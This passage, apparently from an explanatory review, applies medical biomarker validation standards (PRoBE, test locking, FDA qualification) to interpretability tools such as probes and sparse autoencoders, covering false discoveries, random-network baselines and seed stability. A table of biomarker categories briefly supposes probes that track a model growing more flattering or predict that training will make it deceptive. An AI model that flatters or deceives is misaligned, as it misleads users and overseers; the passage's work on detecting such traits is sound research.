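The 2001 scheme accepted samples chosen for convenience in the early phases. The network later adopted a stricter design called PRoBE, published in 2008 and summarised in the EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design*. Under PRoBE, researchers define who the test is for and enrol people from that population. They collect and store everyone's samples in the same way, before anyone knows who has the disease or will develop it. Once the outcomes are known, they randomly select cases and controls from the enrolled group. The laboratory then measures the marker without knowing which samples came from cases and which from controls.

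This design would have prevented several of the errors described earlier. Uniform collection prevents clinics from handling the blood of cases and controls differently. Random selection avoids comparing severe cases with unusually healthy controls. Because the laboratory measures the marker last, the result cannot influence who gets a biopsy, and no doctor treats anyone based on an unproven test.

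PRoBE also advises against routinely matching controls to cases on factors such as age, although Pepe and colleagues had recommended matching for small exploratory studies. Matching removes some misleading differences between the two groups, but the controls no longer represent the people who would take the test, so the false-positive rate becomes hard to interpret.

The main drawback is the number of people needed. About 0.5% of people in a colon cancer screening population have the disease, so the EDRN estimates that researchers would have to enrol 20,000 people to find 100 cancers. They can save money on the assay by running it only on the cases and a random selection of controls.

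Researchers using PRoBE must also decide in advance how well a marker has to perform, which depends on its use. For ovarian cancer screening, one suggested minimum is to catch 20% of cancers a year before diagnosis with a false-positive rate of no more than 2%. A test used to decide which women with a suspicious breast lesion need a biopsy must flag at least 98% of invasive cancers, but a false-positive rate of 75% would be acceptable. All of these women currently have a biopsy, so even that rate would spare a quarter of those without invasive cancer.

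### Locking the test

After the Duke trials, the Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers stop changing a test at two points. The first is the end of discovery, when they record and lock every computational step from the raw data to the prediction. They should then confirm the test on samples not used to build it, if possible without seeing the outcomes until they have made the predictions. They should also release the data and code so that others can check the work.

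The test then moves to a certified clinical laboratory, which can still improve the measurement procedure while establishing analytical validity. The whole test must be validated and locked before a clinical trial of its usefulness begins. The committee calls this second point the "bright line". If researchers change the test after that, they must return to validation and seek approval again from the board that protects patients in research.

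Locking stops researchers from overfitting the test to the validation data. For a probe, locking would mean fixing the model, layer, token position, weights and threshold before looking at any results on the test set.

PRoBE is slightly more flexible about thresholds. Researchers must fix the formula in advance, but they can estimate the threshold from the evaluation data if they have already fixed one of the two error rates. In the breast example, they would find the threshold that flags 98% of the cancers and report the false-positive rate there. They cannot choose whichever threshold looks best. Neither rule would have allowed the unexplained thresholds in the Duke work.

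### Context of use and FDA qualification

A marker can be good for one purpose and bad for another. HDL cholesterol helps predict who will develop heart disease but is a poor guide to whether a treatment prevents it, as the forum post *Analytical Validation of Biomarkers is Not the Full Story* points out. The FDA therefore evaluates a marker for a stated context of use. The agency's *Context of Use Transcript* describes this as a short statement of what the marker is and what it is for, followed by the conditions under which the statement applies. The context determines how much evidence the agency requires.

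The transcript's example is total kidney volume, measured on a scan. Researchers can use it, together with age and a measure of kidney function, to help select patients for trials of treatments for an inherited kidney disease. That context of use does not include judging whether a treatment has worked. Developers can start with a limited context and apply for a broader one as evidence accumulates.

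Once the FDA qualifies a marker, any drug developer can use it in the stated context without presenting the evidence again. Qualification is separate from the approval of tests for patients, so the 23 cancer markers counted earlier are not a subset of the qualified ones. Developers submit a letter of intent, then a plan and then the full evidence, and the agency aims to review these within three, six and ten months respectively (Pagliarulo, 2025, *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform*).

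Few markers have completed the process since the programme began in 2007. The FDA (2026) counted 11 qualified biomarkers on 1 January 2026 and another 63 in development, 53 of which had not got beyond an accepted letter of intent. *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026) reported that the number of qualified biomarkers was still 11 at the end of July.

Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, examined the agency's database as of July 2025, when it listed eight qualified markers. The most recent of these had qualified in 2018, so the other three qualified in the second half of 2025. The median review took 6 months for a letter of intent and 14 months for a plan, roughly twice the targets or more. Developers took a median of 32 months to prepare and submit a plan after the FDA accepted their letter. Collins and colleagues could not calculate the total time to qualification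 because the database gave only the qualification date for markers that had qualified.

In December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified bone density at the hip as a surrogate endpoint (a stand-in for fractures) in late-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs. The context of use is limited to the percentage change over 24 months, measured with a particular kind of X-ray scan, in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture.

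According to *Proxy Praxis*, an account by the US think tank IFP, it took 12 years to qualify bone density as a biomarker. Doctors had measured it routinely since the 1980s, and drug companies had already run the necessary trials, but the data were scattered across many companies. A group of academics began in 2013 and spent about five years obtaining and analysing data on more than 150,000 people from 50 trials. They submitted their letter of intent in 2018, and qualification came seven years later.

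The FDA accepts more biomarkers than these eleven. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (Friends of Cancer Research, 2026) explains that many enter use through the review of a single drug. In July 2025, for example, the FDA allowed one company to use bone density in its main trial, five months before the marker qualified. The small number therefore reflects slow reviews, scarce funding and this other route, as well as the difficulty of validating a marker. Friends of Cancer Research, where Collins and colleagues work, is campaigning for changes to the programme.

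### Seven kinds of biomarker

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) sorts biomarkers into seven categories by use. A marker can belong to several. PSA, for example, can help detect prostate cancer and track it during treatment. In the table, claims marked "hypothetical" illustrate what that kind of claim would look like for a network and are not reported findings.

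| Category | What the marker indicates | Medical example | Claim about a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Whether a condition is present | Chloride in sweat, for cystic fibrosis | The sentiment direction separates positive from negative words |
| Monitoring | How a condition changes over time | Repeated PSA tests in men with prostate cancer | Hypothetical: a probe applied throughout a long conversation tracks how flattering the model has become |
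| Prognostic | How a condition is likely to progress | Total kidney volume, for inherited kidney disease | Activation along the "blissful" direction correlates with how highly Claude ranks an activity |
| Predictive | Who will respond differently to a treatment | A BRAF gene mutation, for the melanoma drug vemurafenib | Hypothetical: steering works better on inputs that activate a certain latent |
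| Response | Whether a treatment is having an effect | The amount of HIV in the blood during treatment | Hypothetical: activation along a refusal direction increases after safety training |
| Safety | Whether a treatment is causing harm | A protein in urine that rises when a drug injures the kidneys | Hypothetical: a change in one direction shows that extra training has damaged another skill |
| Susceptibility or risk | The chance of developing a condition later | BRCA gene mutations, for breast cancer | Hypothetical: a direction in a newly trained model shows that later training is likely to make it deceptive |

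The prognostic example is a loose fit, since the "blissful" direction forecasts a choice and not the course of an existing condition.

Prognostic and predictive markers are particularly easy to confuse. If patients with a marker live longer on a new drug than patients without it, the marker may identify people who benefit from the drug, or the same difference might appear among patients on the standard treatment. In the second case, the marker is only prognostic and does not help in choosing between the drugs. To tell the two apart, researchers generally need to compare both treatments in patients with and without the marker.

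Interpretability researchers would need the same comparison. Suppose a model is steered towards refusal, and it refuses prompts that activate a certain latent more often than prompts that don't. The latent might identify prompts on which steering works well, or just prompts that the model tends to refuse anyway. Researchers could tell which by running both sets of prompts without steering.

### Possible counterparts in a neural network

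To apply medicine's stages to networks, researchers first have to decide what corresponds to each part of a medical study. The patient is one of the harder parts to match. If the claim is that GPT-2 small represents sentiment, each film review can count as a patient, and a researcher can easily collect thousands. But if the claim is about language models in general, each model is a patient, and Tigges and colleagues studied only a few.

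The table pairs each part with a hypothesized counterpart, and the last column gives a condition that each pairing would have to meet.

| In medicine | Example | Proposed counterpart | The pairing works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen | A blood sample | Activations recorded at a chosen layer and token | The conclusion does not depend on an arbitrary choice of layer or token |
| Assay | A test for PSA | A probe, direction or latent that turns activations into a reading | Researchers who build it separately get similar readings |
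| Patient | A man having the test | One input to a model, or one model, depending on the claim | The cases studied represent those the claim covers |
| Disease | Prostate cancer | A property of the input, or a behaviour such as refusal | Researchers can define it without referring to the reading |
| Reference standard | A biopsy | A label from a person, another model or the way the input was made | The label is accurate and does not depend on the reading |
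| Cohort | The men in a trial | A set of inputs or a group of models | A second set can be gathered separately and differs in more than wording |
| Treatment | Surgery or a drug | Steering, retraining or blocking an answer | It changes the target behaviour without much other damage |
| Outcome | Survival | What the model does in use, and the effects on people | Researchers measure it separately from the internal reading |

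## How many discovered features are false discoveries?

One publicly available SAE for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has 32,768 latents. Suppose researchers want to know which of them respond to sentiment. They test whether each one activates differently on positive and negative sentences, and keep those with p < 0.05. If none of the latents responded to sentiment, about 1,638 would still pass by chance.

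Suppose instead that 300 latents respond to sentiment and the test detects 80% of them. The researchers find 240 of these, but 5% of the other 32,468 latents, or about 1,623, also pass. Of the 1,863 hits, 87% are false. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, as with the ovarian cancer test described earlier.

### Correcting for 32,768 tests

Under Bonferroni's rule, the researchers report only latents with a p-value below 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. The chance of reporting even one false latent is then at most 5%.

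Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient rule in 1995. It allows some false findings but limits their expected share, the false discovery rate (FDR), to a chosen level q. The researchers rank the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

and report the first k latents. With q = 0.1, the p-value ranked first has to be below 0.000003, but the one ranked 50th only has to be below 0.00015. The reasoning is that about m × t irrelevant latents will have p-values below any threshold t. If k latents pass in total, the false share is roughly m × t/k, and the rule picks the most lenient threshold that keeps this estimate at or below q.

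The table shows the results of both rules for the example, assuming that the tests are independent and that all 300 real effects are 2.8 times their standard error, the size that gives 80% detection at p < 0.05.

| Rule | p-value needed | Real latents found, of 300 | False latents reported | Average overestimate of the real effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 240 | 1,623 | 12% |
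| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.1 | about 0.00017 | 51 | 6 | 53% |
| Bonferroni | about 0.0000015 | 7 | 0.05 | 85% |

Both corrections leave far fewer false discoveries on the list but miss most of the real latents. More data would help, and labelled sentences are far cheaper to collect than patient data. With four times as many sentences, each real effect would be 5.6 standard errors. The Bonferroni correction would then find about 236 of the 300 real latents, and Benjamini-Hochberg would find about 297, along with 33 false ones.

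Tests on latents that often fire together aren't independent. Bonferroni's guarantee still holds, but the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg works for any correlation by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, a sum of about 11 here.

### Measuring an effect on the data that selected it

The selected effects still look too large after either correction. The last column of the table shows that a stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse, as it does with biomarkers.

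The top score in a large search tends to overstate how well that latent performs. Suppose none of the 32,768 latents is related to sentiment, and researchers test them all on 200 positive and 200 negative sentences. The best latent will typically have an AUC of about 0.62, although its true AUC is 0.5. With only 50 sentences of each kind, the best will have an AUC of roughly 0.74.

To avoid this, Guo, Li and Chen selected latents for eleven tasks on 7,063 prompts in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), using the Benjamini-Hochberg rule within each task. They took all later measurements on 1,755 other prompts. They point out that controlling false selections does not show what changing a latent will do.

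### Model-X knockoffs

The rules above apply to latents tested one at a time. A latent for exclamation marks might pass such a test only because it tends to fire alongside a latent for praise. Statisticians developed Model-X knockoffs to find variables that add information about a label beyond what the other variables already provide. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE. It has four steps:

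1. **Make decoys.** For each latent, the researcher generates a decoy variable, or knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does. Exchanging any latents with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. The researcher makes the decoys without using the labels, so they contain no information about sentiment that the real latents lack.
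2. **Fit one model to both.** The researcher predicts the label from the latents and decoys together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero. Latent j has coefficient βⱼ and its decoy has coefficient β̃ⱼ.
3. **Compare each latent with its decoy.** The statistic is Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|. A latent that adds information should have a large positive W. An irrelevant latent is interchangeable with its decoy, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive.
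4. **Set the threshold.** Because of this symmetry, the number of latents with W at or below −t indicates how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. The "knockoff+" threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

The researcher reports every latent with W at or above this threshold. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee hold in small samples. It also means that with q = 0.1 the method reports either no latents or at least ten.

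Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through Pythia-70M and selected the 512 latents, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of highly active latents encode sentiment information and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

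The claim about the 75% does not follow. A latent can fail because the sample was too small, as in the example above, where the Benjamini-Hochberg rule missed 249 of the 300 real latents. It can also fail because it is redundant. If two latents track sentiment equally well, neither adds much to the other, and both may fall below the threshold.

Enkhbayar's figures suggest that some informative latents were not selected. W was positive for 332 latents and zero or negative for 180. If irrelevant latents split evenly between positive and negative, at most about 360 were irrelevant and at least about 150 were informative. The selected list should contain only about 116 of these if its FDR is 10%.

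Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative W as actively misleading. But the method relies on irrelevant latents having negative values about half the time, so chance would produce a few strongly negative ones.

The 512 latents are only 1.6% of the dictionary. They were chosen by activity, without using the labels, so the selection doesn't undermine the FDR guarantee. But the 25% figure applies only to latents that are active on average. A latent for one rare word of praise would probably have been excluded before the test.

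The 10% target is itself uncertain. Enkhbayar claims in the introduction that the method does not assume normality, but acknowledges in the abstract that the decoys were drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the latents. SAE latents are never negative and are usually zero. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of sentences, whereas a normally distributed decoy would be nonzero on practically every sentence and negative on many. Such a decoy is not interchangeable with the original, so the symmetry in step 3 may not hold. Researchers could find out how much this matters by running the method on simulated latents that are equally sparse and have known effects.

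Enkhbayar also reports that a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, as further evidence that the latents carry a signal. But Enkhbayar measured accuracy on the same sentences used to fit the classifier, so the result does not show how well the latents predict sentiment in new text. The text and a figure caption are also inconsistent about whether the classifier used all the latents and decoys or only the selected latents. Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and another draw of decoys would probably have produced a somewhat different list. An FDR of 10% is an average over such repetitions, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false.

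### Comparing with a random network

The methods so far all count a discovery as false only if it has no real association with the label. In breast cancer, that standard was too easy to meet because most large sets of random genes predicted survival. It may also be too easy in neural networks, since almost anything a network computes from a sentence carries some information about the sentence.

Researchers working with probes noticed the problem early. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets the same arbitrary label wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. If it does nearly as well on the control task as on a real one, such as identifying parts of speech, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang recommended reporting the difference between the two accuracies.

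Control tasks replace the labels, but researchers can also replace the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early Google language model, with all its weights randomized.

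The random BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the researchers took the principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most, and correlated them with sentiment. Some correlations had p < 0.05, though they would not be expected to survive correction for multiple comparisons. A probe trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This may not be luck, because even in a random network a given word always starts from the same vector, so the activations still reflect which words a sentence contains.

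To find out what training adds, the researchers ran the same analysis on a trained network and on B random ones. They calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Even 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. The researchers used 100 in each of three tests:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.
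- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Geography in Pythia-160m.** A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The word embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did better than that, and by the end the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

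A model can contain the information even if it fails to beat a random network. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely identify from the words themselves. For sentiment, overfitting could have hidden a real advantage, because BERT has 768 activations per token and each probe was trained on only about 900 sentences. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. Sentiment is unlikely to be a false discovery, since ablating the sentiment direction in the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied greatly reduced accuracy, while ablating random directions had almost no effect.

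A random network is only one possible null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes several, which suit different claims:

| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The probe has found more than a chance fit to the labels |
| Random rotation of the activations | The distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on particular axes, such as individual neurons |
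| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the model learned about single words | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Training contributed to the finding |
| One block of layers made random | The rest of the trained network | That block contributed to the finding |
| A partly trained copy | What the model learned early in training | The finding depends on later training |

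Several of these nulls need no retraining and take little more compute than running the model once. However, the paper treats false positives as the easier problem and argues that a deeper problem is that incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with random weights. As a control, they also took trained models and replaced each word's embedding with new random noise each time the word appeared.

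They then measured how easily a language model could explain the latents. The model wrote a description of each latent from passages that activated it. Given other passages with certain tokens marked, it then used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The AUC of these judgments is the interpretability score.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The control helps explain why random networks can score so well. As long as each word has a consistent vector, an SAE can assign it a latent, and a description such as "the word 'nature'" is easy to write and check. The control uses fresh noise every time, so its vectors contain no information about the word.

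Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties, but generally stayed low in random models because their latents responded to one or a few tokens.

Defenders of SAEs relied on the same difference in a forum thread about the paper, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One argued that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain automatically, so they raise the scores for random networks, and pointed out that all three sampled latents shown for those networks responded to single tokens. A trained model also has latents that track a token's position in the text, which the commenter did not expect to find in a random one. Another reply blamed the evaluation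 methods and predicted that latents from random networks would prove much worse on closer inspection.

The thread also cites a check that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model. When the model's weights were random, many latents responded to single tokens. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training had created structure beyond the distribution of words in the data. This is good evidence that SAEs can find something learned, but it comes from a very small model and depends on the researchers' judgment of which interpretations were convincing.

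Heap and colleagues largely agree with the defenders. They don't deny that SAEs may find features in trained models that they wouldn't find in random ones, but they argue that a high average interpretability score isn't evidence of such features. One participant in the thread was less reassuring, and was unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. If so, a latent could describe the text well and still reveal little about how the network works.

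### SAEs that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that restrict either the encoder or the decoder, which is the dictionary of directions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only its activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
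- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The restricted versions scored close to the ordinary SAE on several common tests. They scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, based on how accurately a language model could use a latent's description to predict which passages activated it. They scored 0.69 on predicting a concept from the single best latent, compared with 0.72. On a test of changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others, such as the language people speak there, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE 0.72.

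For probing and editing, the comparison uses whichever restricted version did best, and no single version did best on both. These are the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Share of activation variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
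| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The researchers made 30 comparisons for each measure across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, with three random seeds per SAE. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on single-latent probing and in 20 on editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. Ordinary SAEs are usually better, but often by less than one might expect against a partly random alternative.

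The arithmetic at the start of this section helps explain the probing result. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. If so, we can infer little from the best latent's good score about how the SAE found that latent.

The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions but has plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The decoder's high editing score therefore does not show that random directions are good enough. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions almost certainly cannot match a given feature closely,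 but a partial match may be enough for these tests.

The stricter versions avoid this objection, and on layer 12 they did clearly worse at editing. However, the editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. One frozen decoder trained on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and predicted concepts no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The ordinary SAEs for that model scored only 0.53, and at layer 19 of Gemma they scored 0.51, against 0.49 for the frozen versions, so on those layers the test hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one.

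Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations to compare with the latents. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then looked for a latent close to each true direction.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only the k largest coefficients, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all of those were the most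 common ones.

TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable, at least when they were equally common, so the other designs' failures were not inevitable. But its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the ordinary one. The artificial features were also active independently, unlike real ones.

### False features and uninformative scores

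If a random system scores as well as a trained one, the score may not measure whether features are real, so the result doesn't by itself show that the trained system's features are unreal. Similarly, a blood test that is positive in 30% of sick people and 30% of healthy people can't distinguish the two groups, and its results are no evidence that the sick people are healthy.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. The odds that a latent is real, after seeing its score, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

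probability of this score if the latent is real / probability of this score if it is not

If real and spurious latents are equally likely to have a score of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score does not change the odds that a latent is real. Someone who already had good reason to believe the latent is real can still believe it, but cannot cite the score as support.

To conclude that a latent is not a real feature, researchers need a measure that real features are known to pass and spurious ones are known to fail. The artificial data provided such a measure, because a latent far from all 3,200 true directions is a false discovery, however well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Explained variance is a poor measure, since in the same experiment it was about 0.71 whether the SAE had recovered 43% of the features or 7%.

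For real networks, the evidence against individual latents is more indirect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that only 30% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents were shared across random seeds. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

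*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. Chanin measured how much each score changed when he reran the test on the same SAE with a new random seed, whether it tracked the truth on artificial data, and whether it could distinguish SAEs at different points in training. Two of the scores failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and he recommends that researchers stop using them. The others were also noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed, though much of the audit used only Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from SAEBench, so some of the small gaps they found may reflect noise in the tests.

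## Do two analysts get the same answer from the same network?

A laboratory has to show that it can measure a protein before it can test whether the protein indicates cancer. The older Alzheimer's tests described earlier often failed at this first step. Laboratories check four main properties of an assay, and each has a rough equivalent for interpretability tools.

| Property | Blood test | SAE | Probe | Circuit-finding method |
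|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same laboratory measures a sample twice and gets nearly the same result | Retraining with a new random seed gives the same latents | Retraining on another sample of the same texts gives the same direction | Another sample of the same prompts gives the same circuit |
| Reproducibility | Other laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, agree | Another team, with its own data and settings, finds the same latents | Another team, with its own labelled texts, gets similar readings | Another analyst, with different but reasonable settings, finds the same circuit |
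| Accuracy | The result matches a sample of known concentration | A latent fires when the property in its label is present, and only then | The readings match trusted labels | The method finds a circuit that someone deliberately built into a network |
| Detection limit | The lowest concentration that the test can tell from none | The rarest or weakest feature that gets a latent of its own | The weakest instance of the property that the probe can tell from its absence | The smallest effect that stands out from those of irrelevant components |

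Linear probes are the easiest of the three to repeat. For a given set of labelled examples, the usual training methods have a single best solution, so the random seed hardly matters. Different examples or methods can still give different directions, although the five sentiment directions Tigges and colleagues found were very similar. SAEs and circuits depend much more on choices unrelated to the network under study.

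### Retraining an SAE with a new seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. To compare two SAEs, they used an algorithm that pairs their latents one-to-one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the dictionary directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

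In the study that reported the 30% figure for Llama-3-8B, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Latents in larger SAEs are also less likely to recur across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents in a 512-latent SAE had a match under another seed, compared with 54.5% in a 32,768-latent SAE.

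Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic. They reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and argued that researchers can achieve high consistency by choosing the right design. The figure is the average cosine similarity between paired latents, not the share of latents that recurred, so even poor matches contribute to it. It is also close to a best case, because they chose the settings that gave the most consistent results of those they tried. Still, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so their SAEs were probably more repeatable than those of Paulo and Belrose, which had twice as many latents. The average similarity was 0.51 for the latents that fired least often and 0.96 for those that fired most.

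The two teams also disagree about which design is more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) relay a suggestion that latents that never fire may explain part of the conflict, but they don't settle the question.

The largest of these experiments supports Paulo and Belrose. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In an ordinary SAE with a similar number of active latents, 81% of latents were stable and almost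 none were unstable, but that SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (0.83 versus 0.89).

Unstable latents mattered less to the reconstruction. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, and removing four times as many did less damage. But the unstable latents from one run together covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another, so they were not pure noise. If activations vary within a plane, any two non-parallel directions in it can describe every point, so two SAEs can learn different pairs and reconstruct the activations equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where features confined to a plane recurred only about 25% of the time and the others almost always. This may not explain every unstable latent in a real model, but it shows how a claim about the region can replicate when a claim about one latent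 does not.

Seed stability also passed a random-weights test that automatic interpretability scores had failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds, although many still had high-scoring descriptions.

### Attempts to make latents repeatable

More training helps, but in the GPT-2 experiment the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference in both cases, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the latents would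 recur.

Even these figures may overstate the agreement. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of the pairs, both latents have the same index in their SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of representative data points and appeared to be much more stable across training runs. But Brzozowski and Chung found that every run had begun with the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training started. When they gave the runs different starting points on Pythia-160M, the trained dictionaries differed more for archetypal SAEs than for ordinary TopK SAEs, with average distances of about 0.35 and 0.17.

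*Aligned Training* (2026), by the same researchers, introduces a method that keeps each latent's encoder weights and dictionary direction aligned. The method made TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B more similar across seeds throughout training.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and performed comparably on standard tests. The method requires training several SAEs first and discards rarely recurring latents that may still be useful. Researchers who keep a single SAE can at least report how many of its latents recur, as Song and colleagues and a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommend.

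### Latents that miss cases

A latent can be repeatable and still inaccurate. Naming a latent from the passages that activate it can reveal false positives but not the cases the latent misses. Similarly, a prostate cancer trial that offered biopsies only to men with a high PSA would miss cancers in men with a lower PSA. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. If a latent for harmful requests has low sensitivity, studying it shows how the model handles some harmful requests but perhaps not others.

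In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured missed cases using the first letters of words, where the right answer is never in doubt. One latent in Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with S, but it missed some, including "short". Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of firings that are correct), was 0.81. If every firing were correct, that score would mean the latent caught about 68% of the S words.

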